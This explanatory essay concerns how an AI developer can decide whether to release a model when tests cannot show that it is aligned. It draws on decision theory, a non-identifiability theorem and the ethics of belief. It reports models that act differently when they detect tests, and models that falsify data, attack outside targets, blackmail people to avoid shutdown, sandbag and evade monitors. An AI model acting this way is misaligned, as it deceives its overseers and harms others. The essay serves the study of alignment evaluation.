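# Working beliefs and decision rules for AI developers when evidence cannot show whether a system is aligned

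## What choice faces a developer who cannot tell whether a model is aligned?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. A company that trains a large AI model shapes the model's aims only indirectly, by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, and then has to judge from the model's behaviour whether the training worked. A model may behave well because it has the aims its developer intended, or it may behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Both kinds of model can produce the same test results, so more testing may not show the developer which kind it has. The developer must still decide whether to release the model. That decision raises old problems in epistemology, the study of what one may reasonably believe, and in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

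### Alignment, and two kinds of claim about it

Definitions of alignment differ mainly over whose intentions count. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines a system as aligned to a party when the objectives it pursues are the ones that party has in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes alignment as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of a developer, a user or a whole society. Whose intentions count matters because a model that serves its developer faithfully may leave its users with less control. In a release decision the developer's intentions come first, so an alignment hypothesis is a claim about whether a model pursues what its developers intend, including in situations nobody has tested.

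Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human intentions vary, conflict and change, and that people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards. Outcomes alone cannot show whether a system is aligned, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He concludes that anyone who wants to test for alignment must define the target in advance. A developer preparing a release can partly do this by writing down what the model should and should not do, and Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. His objections apply more strongly to claims about how a model will behave in all situations.

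Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how misalignment can go unnoticed. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. During training, an agent seeking the coin would have behaved exactly like one seeking that location. The difference appeared only when the researchers moved the coin, and the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

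A developer may be unable to settle whether a model is aligned by running more tests. If the model's behaviour depends on signs that someone is testing it, a property known as evaluation awareness, each new test may simply prompt more good behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that this matters more as models improve, because once a model has dangerous capabilities, whether it would use them matters as much as whether it could, and good behaviour confined to tests undermines the assessment of whether it would. The developer then faces two hypotheses, that the model is aligned or that it complies only while tested. The developer cannot tell them apart if they give the same probability to every observation the developer can make with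 the available means. A recent non-identifiability theorem formalises this problem.

A broader question is whether alignment is tractable, meaning that people can solve it with the methods and time they are likely to have. Leike (2026), who works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the hopeful case in *Alignment is not solved*. He relies on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the exchange. By that measure, successive Claude models became markedly more aligned over six months of 2025, and much of the improvement came from simple interventions. He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce, and that the problem remains unsolved for systems beyond human understanding.

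His colleague Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned but is less reassured by this. He argues that the misaligned models researchers have caught so far were easy to catch, often because they wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce catastrophic misalignment by itself. He has since cut that figure to 1–5%, because developers have scaled up this stage a great deal without such misalignment appearing. He had given 20–25% to another danger, that heavy training on long real-world tasks would select for agents that seek power and hide their aims. He still considers this danger the most concerning, since developers have barely begun such training and so have barely tested the idea. Anthropic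 remarked in 2023 that pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones for some time.

A developer can fail at an easy problem or succeed at a hard one, so the difficulty of alignment in general does not settle whether a particular model is aligned. The field's overall prospects matter for research budgets and for how fast to build, but the decision to release a model depends on that model itself.

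### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists distinguish acts, which the chooser controls, from states, which she does not. Each combination of an act and a state gives an outcome, and a number called a utility measures how good that outcome is. Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994) illustrates this with an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of 15 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 18 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the act's utilities weighted by the probability of each state. If the probability of rain is 0.1, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which is higher than 15, so the rule favors leaving it. If the probability is 0.5 and the utilities stay the same, leaving it has an expected utility of only 9, so the rule favors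 carrying it.

The probability can be a credence, meaning a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than a measured frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that expected-utility theorists often read it this way. This reading suits alignment well because a finished model either is aligned or is not, and only the developer's confidence lies in between.

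Suppose, then, that a developer has three acts open to it. Full deployment means releasing the model widely, with broad permissions to act. Restricted deployment means releasing it to fewer people, for less critical uses and with narrower permissions. Holding back means no release. The utilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them:

| | Model is aligned | Model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
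| Full deployment | 100 | −900 |
| Restricted deployment | 60 | −40 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 |

The gap between −900 and −40 reflects Bengio and colleagues' point about loss of control, that the damage a system could do depends on the importance of the systems it touches, the resources it can reach and the actions its operators authorise. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to do damage that a customer-service chatbot lacks. A theoretical result also supports including the middle row. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves under idealised assumptions that delegating every possible decision to an AI system makes sense only if its values are very close to one's own, but that delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational despite significant misalignment.

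Full deployment is the best act if the model is aligned, and holding back is the best if it is misaligned. Restricted deployment is best in neither state. Now let p be the developer's credence that the model is aligned, so that its credence in misalignment is 1 − p. The expected utilities are:

- full deployment: 100p − 900(1 − p) = 1000p − 900
- restricted deployment: 60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40
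- holding back: 0

Restricted deployment beats holding back when 100p − 40 is above 0, which means p is above 0.4. Full deployment beats restricted deployment when 1000p − 900 is above 100p − 40, which means p is above 860/900, or about 0.956. So a developer who maximises expected utility holds back when p is below 0.4, restricts deployment between 0.4 and about 0.956, and deploys fully above that. Restricted deployment is the best choice over more than half of the range of p, even though a developer who knew whether the model was aligned would never choose it.

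| Credence in alignment | Full deployment | Restricted deployment | Holding back | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −600 | −10 | 0 | Hold back |
| 0.70 | −200 | 30 | 0 | Restrict |
| 0.93 | 30 | 53 | 0 | Restrict |
| 0.98 | 80 | 58 | 0 | Deploy fully |

In the row for 0.93, a developer who considered only full release or no release would choose full release, since 30 is better than 0, and would miss a better option.

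The sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. If the worst outcome were −90 instead of −900, the outcomes would keep the same ranking, but full deployment would be the best act at any credence above about 0.556. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no verdict. The zero for holding back is therefore only a reference point. Using the same zero in both columns, however, reflects a judgement that keeping a good model off the market does no harm beyond the loss of its benefits.

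The table also leaves out that alignment comes in degrees and that a misaligned model might do no damage for years. Thoma's *Decision Theory* discusses the distinction between "grand world" problems, which list everything the chooser cares about, and the "small world" problems that people can solve. On one view it reports, using a small-world problem is rational to the extent that the chooser has good reason to expect the full problem to give the same answer. No one can promise that the answers would match here, so the table only illustrates the reasoning.

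It also assumes that the developer's act does not affect which state is the true one. That is nearly right for a single finished model, although Großmann observes that widespread use of AI may shift the preferences by which people later judge it. The assumption fails for the problem of alignment as a whole. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work could bring existential risk from misalignment, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, down to 7%. In his view, the risk depends heavily on how much people try. Developers' own efforts therefore partly determine whether alignment proves tractable.

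### Where the probability comes from

The choice now depends on p. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that the word "risk" covered two different things, one measurable and one not. Hansson describes the scale that grew from this distinction. Under risk the chooser knows the probabilities, under uncertainty she knows something about them, and under ignorance she knows only what might happen. But Thoma reports a convention on which "uncertainty" covers cases where the chooser can judge the probabilities for herself, and older textbooks use the word for what Hansson calls ignorance.

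A developer may not need an exact figure for p. If the developer can say only that p lies between 0.5 and 0.9, restricted deployment has the highest expected utility throughout that range. If the developer can justify only a wider range, from 0.3 to 0.98, any of the three acts could have the highest expected utility, and the rule does not select one.

Not everyone accepts that this kind of ignorance exists. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) sets out the argument that if a person's choices satisfy certain postulates, an observer can infer numerical probabilities from them, which turns much or perhaps all of Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty into risk. An observer could then infer a developer's p from the bets it takes. Ellsberg's paper is famous for cases in which sensible people break the postulates. Even where the method works, it gives the probability on which the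 developer acts without showing whether anything supports that probability.

A developer needs a probability that the model is aligned to compare the expected utility of its options, but it has no good way to estimate one when the evidence fits both hypotheses equally well. It has no long record of similar models whose alignment was later checked, so it cannot use a frequency. Its test results don't help either, because results that both hypotheses predict equally well don't change its credence. Two developers who start with credences of 0.5 and 0.97 that the same model is aligned will still hold those credences after watching it pass the same thousand tests. Expected utility then favours restricted deployment for the first and full deployment for the second, and the difference comes from their starting credences rather than anything they observed.

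### Believing, assuming and acting

A developer who cannot tell whether a model is aligned must decide what to believe, what to assume for planning, and what to do, and the answers need not match. The question about belief is how confident the developer can justifiably be that the model is aligned, and whether it can justifiably believe this outright. Planning often requires an assumption before anyone knows the answer. A team may design a product assuming that the model is aligned, or build safeguards assuming that it is not. A working belief is an assumption used in this way when the evidence does not settle whether it is true. The team may actually believe it, or may only accept it, which means treating it as true for a particular purpose.

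What to do also depends on the payoffs. A developer with a credence of 0.7 thinks its model is more likely aligned than not, and may reasonably have engineers prepare for a wide release. Full deployment would still be the worst of its three acts, at −200. It is therefore dangerous to base the deployment decision on the planning premise alone. A developer that took "the model is aligned" as certain would deploy fully, and one that took "the model is misaligned" as certain would hold back. Neither would choose restricted deployment, which looks attractive only to a developer that considers both columns of the table.

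## When does evidence fail to separate the hypotheses?

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a credence when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 0.8 that a model is aligned amounts to odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The rule multiplies those odds by a single number:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if aligned ÷ probability of the observation if misaligned)

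The likelihood ratio of a test result is its probability if the model is aligned divided by its probability if the model is misaligned. If an aligned model would pass a test 90% of the time and a misaligned one 30% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the odds that the model is aligned from, say, 4:1 to 12:1. If both would pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4:1, however many such tests the model passes.

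With the payoffs set out earlier, restricted deployment has an expected utility of 40 for a developer with a credence of 0.8 and 10 for one with a credence of 0.5, while full deployment has expected utilities of −100 and −400 respectively. Both should restrict the model, although their credences differ and the tests give neither a reason to change theirs. Because the tests cannot tell the hypotheses apart, a developer should give each a probability of one half only if they did so before testing.

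Testing can still raise a developer's credence in alignment, because some misaligned models misbehave openly. Suppose a developer starts with a credence of 0.6 that its model is aligned, 0.15 that it complies only while tested, and 0.25 that it is misaligned in a way testers would certainly notice. Clean results rule out the last possibility and raise the other two credences in proportion, to 0.8 and 0.2. But the odds of alignment against test-only compliance stay at 4 to 1. Full deployment needs odds better than 21.5 to 1 in the running example, and the developer cannot reach them by repeating tests that a model that complies only while tested would also pass.

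### The non-identifiability theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states conditions under which the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. He calls any finite test procedure an evaluation regime, such as a fixed benchmark or a team of people trying to provoke bad behaviour. The regime determines which exchanges with the model an evaluator can observe. An alignment hypothesis, written θ, specifies how the model would act in every possible exchange, including those outside the regime.

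The evaluation-awareness signal, Z, is any information the model receives that correlates with being tested, such as an explicit announcement, the format of the prompts, or the typical subject of the questions. The model does not have to represent Z as a sign of a test. A model that has merely overfitted to the look of benchmark questions counts as evaluation-aware in this sense, and so does one that behaves well in tests in order to pass them.

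For any hypothesis, the indistinguishability set contains all the hypotheses that give the same probability to every set of results the regime could produce. The theorem concerns when this set has more than one member. It assumes that:

- the evaluator sees only behaviour, and only in a finite set of exchanges;
- the space of hypotheses is rich enough to include models whose behaviour depends on Z;
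- at least two hypotheses agree on all the tested exchanges and disagree on some untested ones.

Under these assumptions no test within the regime can tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof writes out the probability of observing a particular exchange, h, made up of the evaluator's messages o₁, o₂ and so on and the model's replies a₁, a₂ and so on:

P(h | θ) = average over z of the product, for every turn i, of P(oᵢ | earlier turns) × π_θ(aᵢ | earlier turns, oᵢ, z)

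Here π_θ is the probability that a model of type θ gives that reply, and the average is over the values of the signal that can occur in the test. The evaluator's messages follow the test protocol, so their probabilities are the same whichever hypothesis is true. The replies also have the same probabilities, by assumption. Since every factor matches, the likelihood ratio is 1. A better scoring method cannot separate the hypotheses, because it would use the same data.

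The conclusion rests mainly on the third assumption, that the two hypotheses agree on everything tested. If they do, the tests cannot separate them, even without evaluation awareness. Software engineers face the same limit in black-box testing, where a program's correct behaviour on some inputs does not show how it will behave on others. Evaluation awareness matters because it gives a reason why a model's behaviour might change exactly where testing ends. It also explains why adding more tests that the model can recognise would not help.

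In a simulation from the same paper, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava, and blue guardrails mark the safe path in every test layout. One agent always tries to avoid lava. Another does so only when it sees many guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When half the layouts had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also showed that a small language model can comply perfectly under a recognisable test and behave differently outside it.

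Tests can still be useful under his conclusion, since they find failures and measure behaviour within their own range. He also does not claim that a model which passes is probably deceptive. The theorem assigns no probabilities to the hypotheses, so a developer could accept it and still be 99% confident that its model is aligned, as long as that confidence rested on something other than the tests.

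The paper also gives the developer a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and real use. Let I be the mutual information between the signal and the setting, which measures how much the signal reveals about which setting the model is in. The probability of any set of actions then differs between the two settings by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, in natural units, the difference is at most 0.1. If I is zero, there is no difference, and the developer can treat the tests as an ordinary sample of the model's behaviour. A model that misbehaved in 0.3% of situations would then have only about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 randomly chosen ones without misbehaving.

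More realistic tests therefore narrow the gap, but how narrow it needs to be depends on the stakes. Even if the gap is at most 0.1, an action that never occurs in tests could occur in a tenth of real cases. If that action is the one that gives the developer a loss of 900, a limit of 0.1 is far too high.

### Goals, mechanisms and behaviour

Inferring an agent's aims from its behaviour was already difficult before people worried about models that notice tests. A father who loses every game of chess to his daughter may be a weak player trying to win, or a good player losing on purpose. His moves fit both explanations, and an observer can choose between them only by assuming something about his skill. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that, in general, nobody can recover an agent's goals from its behaviour alone. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to do this,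 gets its positive results by adding assumptions. According to Santos-Grueiro, these typically include that the agent pursues its goal optimally and that its behaviour does not depend on how the observer collects the data. A model that behaves differently when it notices a test violates the second assumption.

The two problems should not worry a developer equally. Two goals could in principle lead to the same behaviour in every situation, tested or not. A developer who could not tell which one its model had would lose nothing, because the outcomes would be the same. But the pair in Santos-Grueiro's theorem behave differently once the model is in use, and in the running example one leads to a gain of 100 and the other to a loss of 900.

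His theorem also assumes that the evaluator sees only behaviour. Looking inside the model might not settle the question either, a possibility Paul Christiano considers in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Christiano imagines an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show afterwards. Some actions lead the cameras to show happy people by making people happy, and others by tampering with the cameras. Different mechanisms inside the system's predictive model would produce the prediction in the two cases, and Christiano asks whether an efficient method for telling such mechanisms apart always exists.

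An example from number theory shows how evidence can fail to separate two hypotheses. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It takes a random smaller number a, raises it to the power n, divides by n and checks whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail. With n = 15 and a = 2, for example, the remainder is 8. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice of a, as do the other Carmichael numbers. Primes pass because they have no smaller factors, while Carmichael numbers pass because of a series of coincidences among their factors. Someone who had only the Fermat test could not tell which explanation applied to a number that passed. If they used the test to search for a prime with a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers, they might well end up with a Carmichael number.

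Better primality tests exist, and Christiano knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms produce the same result and nobody has an efficient way to tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished well enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible computation, so the lack of a known counterexample is weak support. Mathematicians also had the Fermat test long before they had a reliable replacement, which suggests that a training process could find a mechanism without finding a way to recognise it. If there were no efficient way to tell mechanisms apart, interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would fail for the same reason as other approaches. A researcher could understand the computation and still not know which mechanism produced a particular result.

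ARC was looking for a guarantee that covers the worst case, so this does not mean there is an 80% chance that misalignment is undetectable. Detection could work on every model anyone builds even if no such guarantee is available. Christiano expects that even in fairly pessimistic worlds, developers could manage the problem for a long time, perhaps until AI systems were well beyond human ability.

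### Inseparable in principle, by behaviour, or for now

Whether developers can distinguish two hypotheses depends on how they observe the system, and they can sometimes improve their methods. In the strongest case, the hypotheses are inseparable in principle, meaning that every feasible observation would have the same probability under both. Two goals that always lead to the same conduct and the same internal computations would be inseparable in this way, but harmlessly. Christiano's mechanisms, if they exist, would be a harmful example, because the difference is real but no feasible computation can reveal it.

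Hypotheses that are inseparable by behaviour predict the same test results but different internal workings. Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes this situation. He says an evaluator can still separate two such hypotheses if they assign different probabilities to the model's internal states even where its replies are identical. An evaluator who records those states as well as the replies then has evidence with a likelihood ratio other than 1.

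Other hypotheses are inseparable only for now. The hypotheses about the coin-collecting agent described earlier were inseparable until somebody moved the coin. Deployment may also separate hypotheses, since a model that complies only during tests will sooner or later act differently outside them. But waiting for that evidence may allow the damage the developer hoped to avoid. The value of a safer test, and of waiting for one, depends on how harmful and permanent a mistake would be.

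A developer often cannot tell which kind of tie it faces. If this year's interpretability tools fail to separate the hypotheses, next year's might succeed, or there might be nothing to find. Santos-Grueiro's theorem proves only that behaviour within a fixed regime is not enough to establish alignment, so it would be a mistake to call alignment "unknowable" because of it.

### What could break the tie

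In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger hopes that interpretability will keep working as models improve. He argues that a more capable model can pretend to be aligned more convincingly in tests, but will not clearly be better at avoiding thoughts about pretending. Inspecting a model's thoughts may therefore still help detect misalignment when testing its behaviour no longer does.

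To use such an inspection, though, a developer needs to know how often a given internal pattern occurs in aligned models and how often it occurs in misaligned ones. Nobody has a collection of models confirmed to have become deceptive without being deliberately trained to, from which to estimate the second rate. Researchers instead train "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately built-in fault, and check whether their methods find it. Hubinger strongly recommends this work, but it doesn't show whether misalignment that arises by accident looks the same inside a model as misalignment that researchers put there.

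Developers can also make a model less likely to notice tests. If its good scores came mainly from noticing them, the scores should then get worse. Anthropic did something close to this in 2025. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his colleagues found and removed a training dataset that was causing much of the evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, and that the finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. He concludes from this and from measurements inside the models that evaluation awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with the overall progress. He does not extend the conclusion to other companies' models. The result is meaningful evidence because the two hypotheses predicted different outcomes. It would be stronger if removing the dataset could have affected only awareness, but it may also have changed the model's conduct directly.

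Knowing how a model was trained affects the starting odds. A developer who finds that training rewarded good conduct mainly when there were signs of supervision should assign a higher prior probability to the hypothesis that the model complies only when tested. Knowing the training also affects how much weight to give a test result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model the company released that September, describes a test with extremely hard security problems and a forbidden shortcut to the answer. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a serious attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after its agents attacked another company, and says it built no training tasks specifically to imitate the test. Astra therefore cannot simply have learned the right answer to this problem. It could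 still have suspected a test, and OpenAI found that in its written reasoning Astra often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible.

The remaining candidate is simplicity. A model that behaves well only under test seems to need extra machinery to detect the test and switch its conduct, so a developer might think it less likely from the start. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary training produced his conditional model without difficulty, so training does not reliably exclude such models. But he trained his model to be conditional, so his result does not show how often training aimed at good behaviour would produce a conditional model.

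A better objection to the appeal to simplicity is that a model with a goal of its own and a general ability to plan would need no special switch, because it could work out that behaving well under test serves the goal. Which hypothesis is simpler then depends on whether training tends to produce such goals, which is a large part of what Leike and Hubinger disagree about.

### How often models notice tests, and what their reasoning reveals

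Current models usually write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers can read it and count how often the model mentions that it might be in a test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, made them in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

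Apollo also gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness and testing lasted only three days.

OpenAI's measurements are more encouraging. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. An automated monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times, a reduction of about 53%. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. It should have been smaller than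 53% if Astra had behaved better only because it noticed the test more often.

Evaluation awareness makes test results worthless only when it is nearly complete. Suppose an aligned model always behaves well, while a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not. If the misaligned model recognises half of all tests, it passes each with probability 0.95. After 100 independent passes, a developer who started at even odds should hold odds of about 170 to 1 for alignment. If the misaligned model recognises 99% of tests, it passes each with probability 0.999, and the same 100 passes raise the odds to only about 1.1 to 1.

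| Share of tests the misaligned model recognises | Its chance of passing one test | Odds of alignment after 100 passes, from 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | about 170 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.999 | about 1.1 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Apollo's figure of 50.6% is based on what the model wrote, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 50.6% to 100%, so the figure may not belong in the first row. The value of the tests depends heavily on the true share. The calculation also treats the tests as independent, which they are not if a model recognises all tests of a certain type.

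A model's awareness that it is being tested can also weaken evidence of misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its assignment and attacked outside targets, all of them simulated. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra frequently considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. The Institute notes that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes this, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But such a belief is reassuring only if the model is good at telling simulated environments from real ones, and some other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits.

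All of these measurements rely on the chain of thought, which is becoming a poorer source of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on purpose without being detected, it succeeded, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide a second line of reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It also stresses that most of the evasion occurred because testers had asked for it, so the results show Astra's capabilities rather than its tendencies.

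OpenAI adds in the longer report that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, which leaves monitors with only its actions to examine. Actions are often enough to expose destructive behaviour, but they help much less in detecting deliberate underperformance, which looks just like lack of ability. If transparency declines in the same way in later models, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its present monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour, and it calls for ways of auditing alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought. Astra's improved conduct is what alignment would predict, but its reduced transparency makes it more probable that a misaligned model would have looked the same.

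### Whether the hard part has been tested

Leike and Hubinger agree about current models and disagree about what their good behaviour implies for more capable ones.

Leike was alarmed in early 2025, before he became optimistic. Companies were sharply increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outcomes. The resulting models cheated on coding tests, lied, and in invented scenarios blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about his concern, but says in *Alignment is not solved* that the memo "didn't age well". His team added some training examples and rewards aimed at the problem, and the rate of blackmail and similar behaviour fell to roughly zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

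This history gives his evidence more weight than a run of good scores alone would have, because the results could have gone the other way. If heavy reinforcement learning produced deception that simple corrections could not remove, that deception had a good chance to appear in 2025. Anyone who predicted it should now be less confident.

He also argues that developers need a model that is about as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that they do not need to align a superintelligence themselves. Human researchers can check such a model's work because it is in their own field, and the model can then help align later systems. He concedes that his team has made little progress on hard tasks that lack a clear measure of success, and that alignment research is one of them. He thinks developers can get around much of this problem by breaking the research into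 parts with measurable results.

Hubinger accepts the results but denies that they bear on the dangers that worry him most. In early 2024 he listed three dangers. One, to which he gave a 10–15% chance of catastrophe, was that reinforcement learning would bring out a misaligned persona, a character that the model has learned to imitate. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why he expects this to get worse. A weak model imitates a superhuman schemer badly, so training favours cruder characters, whose misbehaviour is easy to see. A stronger model can imitate the schemer well enough to earn rewards. On this account, we should expect crude blackmail followed by easy repairs from the weaker models of 2025, whether or not stronger models will be dangerous.

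His greatest worry is training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. He reasons that this training rewards gathering money and influence, since these help with almost any aim, and that enough of this training would produce an agent with stable long-term goals. Such an agent would usually benefit from pretending to be aligned, because training would then leave its goals alone. Once it was pretending, its rewards would no longer depend on its real goals, which could change in any direction. If an agent did pretend and its goals did change, developers would face the two hypotheses in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, that the model is aligned or that it passes every behavioural test by pretending.

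Hubinger changes his mind when evidence bears on a danger. He lowered his estimate of the risk from the first stage of training, raising the odds against catastrophe from about 12 to 1 to about 32 to 1, using the middle of each range. That change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.6. He sees no comparable evidence yet about long real-world tasks.

Some researchers think the danger is smaller because developers will have many chances to learn from failures. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety partly for this reason. He expects progress to stay gradual, so that no single new model gains a decisive advantage and people can correct each failure before the next model arrives. On this view, failures will separate the hypotheses while causing only tolerable harm. The argument is weaker if developers use a misaligned model to help design its successor,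 because it could pass on its own aims without any visible failure. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

On the evidence so far, Leike has good grounds for thinking that developers can correct models whose work people can read and check. Hubinger is right that this evidence tells us little about models trained to pursue long-term goals and able to hide them, since nobody has yet examined one. An experiment could therefore reduce the disagreement. Hubinger proposes training model organisms on long tasks now, while they are still weak enough for researchers to catch, and thinks this has only recently become feasible. If such models kept the aims their trainers intended, his greatest worry would become less likely. If they learned to hide other aims, developers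 could test their detection methods on a known case of the problem.

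## Can it be rational to believe what the evidence leaves open?

A developer whose tests cannot distinguish between two hypotheses could still believe one of them. Its staff may find this easy, since they have worked on the model for months and want it to be good. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether forming a belief this way is acceptable. Their classic texts concern ships, mountains and religion, so applying them to an AI developer extends them to a new subject.

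### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford described a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship was old and not very well built, and had often needed repairs. The owner wondered whether to pay for an overhaul, but talked himself out of his doubts by reasoning that the ship had come home safely from many voyages and that Providence would surely protect so many families. He sincerely believed the ship was sound by the time it sailed, but it sank, and he collected the insurance.

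Clifford held the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths, even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because the fault lay in how he came by his belief. He concluded that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Evidentialism is the view that beliefs should rest only on evidence.

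The owner could have believed in his ship and still had it inspected, so one could argue that the belief did no harm by itself. Clifford agreed that someone who cannot shake off a conviction must still investigate, but he thought that a person who holds a strong belief, or merely wants to hold it, cannot investigate as fairly as a person in doubt. A company can partly avoid this problem by having outsiders such as Apollo Research inspect its model, though the company still decides how much time and access they get.

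Clifford allowed some beliefs about things nobody has observed, although a strict reading of his rule might seem to forbid them. He said we may assume that what we have not observed is like what we have. Astronomers infer that the sun contains hydrogen because sunlight shows the same bright lines that hydrogen produces in a laboratory. Nobody can check the sun directly, but a spectroscope measures light the same way wherever it comes from. Historians trust old manuscripts for a similar reason, because people do not usually forge histories without a motive. Clifford said that a historian who has special reason to suspect the writers can draw only conjectures from what they wrote.

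A developer who infers from good behaviour in tests that a model will behave well in real use makes the same assumption of uniformity. If the model cannot tell the two settings apart, the inference resembles the astronomer's. If the model often detects tests, the developer is closer to the historian with suspect manuscripts, because the developer has a specific reason to think that the tested cases differ from the others. By Clifford's standard, those tests alone do not give the developer the right to believe that the model is aligned.

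Clifford thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities that do not justify belief, because they get better evidence by acting and watching what happens. Restricted deployment fits this advice, since it lets the developer watch the model in real use.

### James's conditions

The philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that we have two aims in forming beliefs, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that Clifford had attended only to the second. Someone who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth. James thought that evidence could not settle how to weigh these aims, and that Clifford's rule reflected a strong fear of being fooled. He compared the rule to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

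James did not conclude that people may believe whatever they like. His permission covers only what he called genuine options, which are choices between two hypotheses that are live, forced and momentous:

- An option is live if both hypotheses seem like real possibilities to the person choosing.
- It is forced if there is no way to avoid choosing.
- It is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are significant and the decision is irreversible.

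James held that a person's hopes and fears may, and must, decide a genuine option that "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds". He argued that leaving the question open is also a decision based on feeling, with the same risk of missing the truth. His main example was religious faith.

The developer's option is live for people such as Leike and Hubinger, who take both hypotheses seriously. But whether an option is live depends on the person rather than the evidence. A developer who had never seriously considered that a model might fake good behaviour would not face a live option, and would mainly need to think more about that possibility.

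It is harder to show that evidence cannot decide whether a system is aligned. James meant questions that are undecidable by their nature, while Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not rule out that other kinds of evidence could tell the hypotheses apart.

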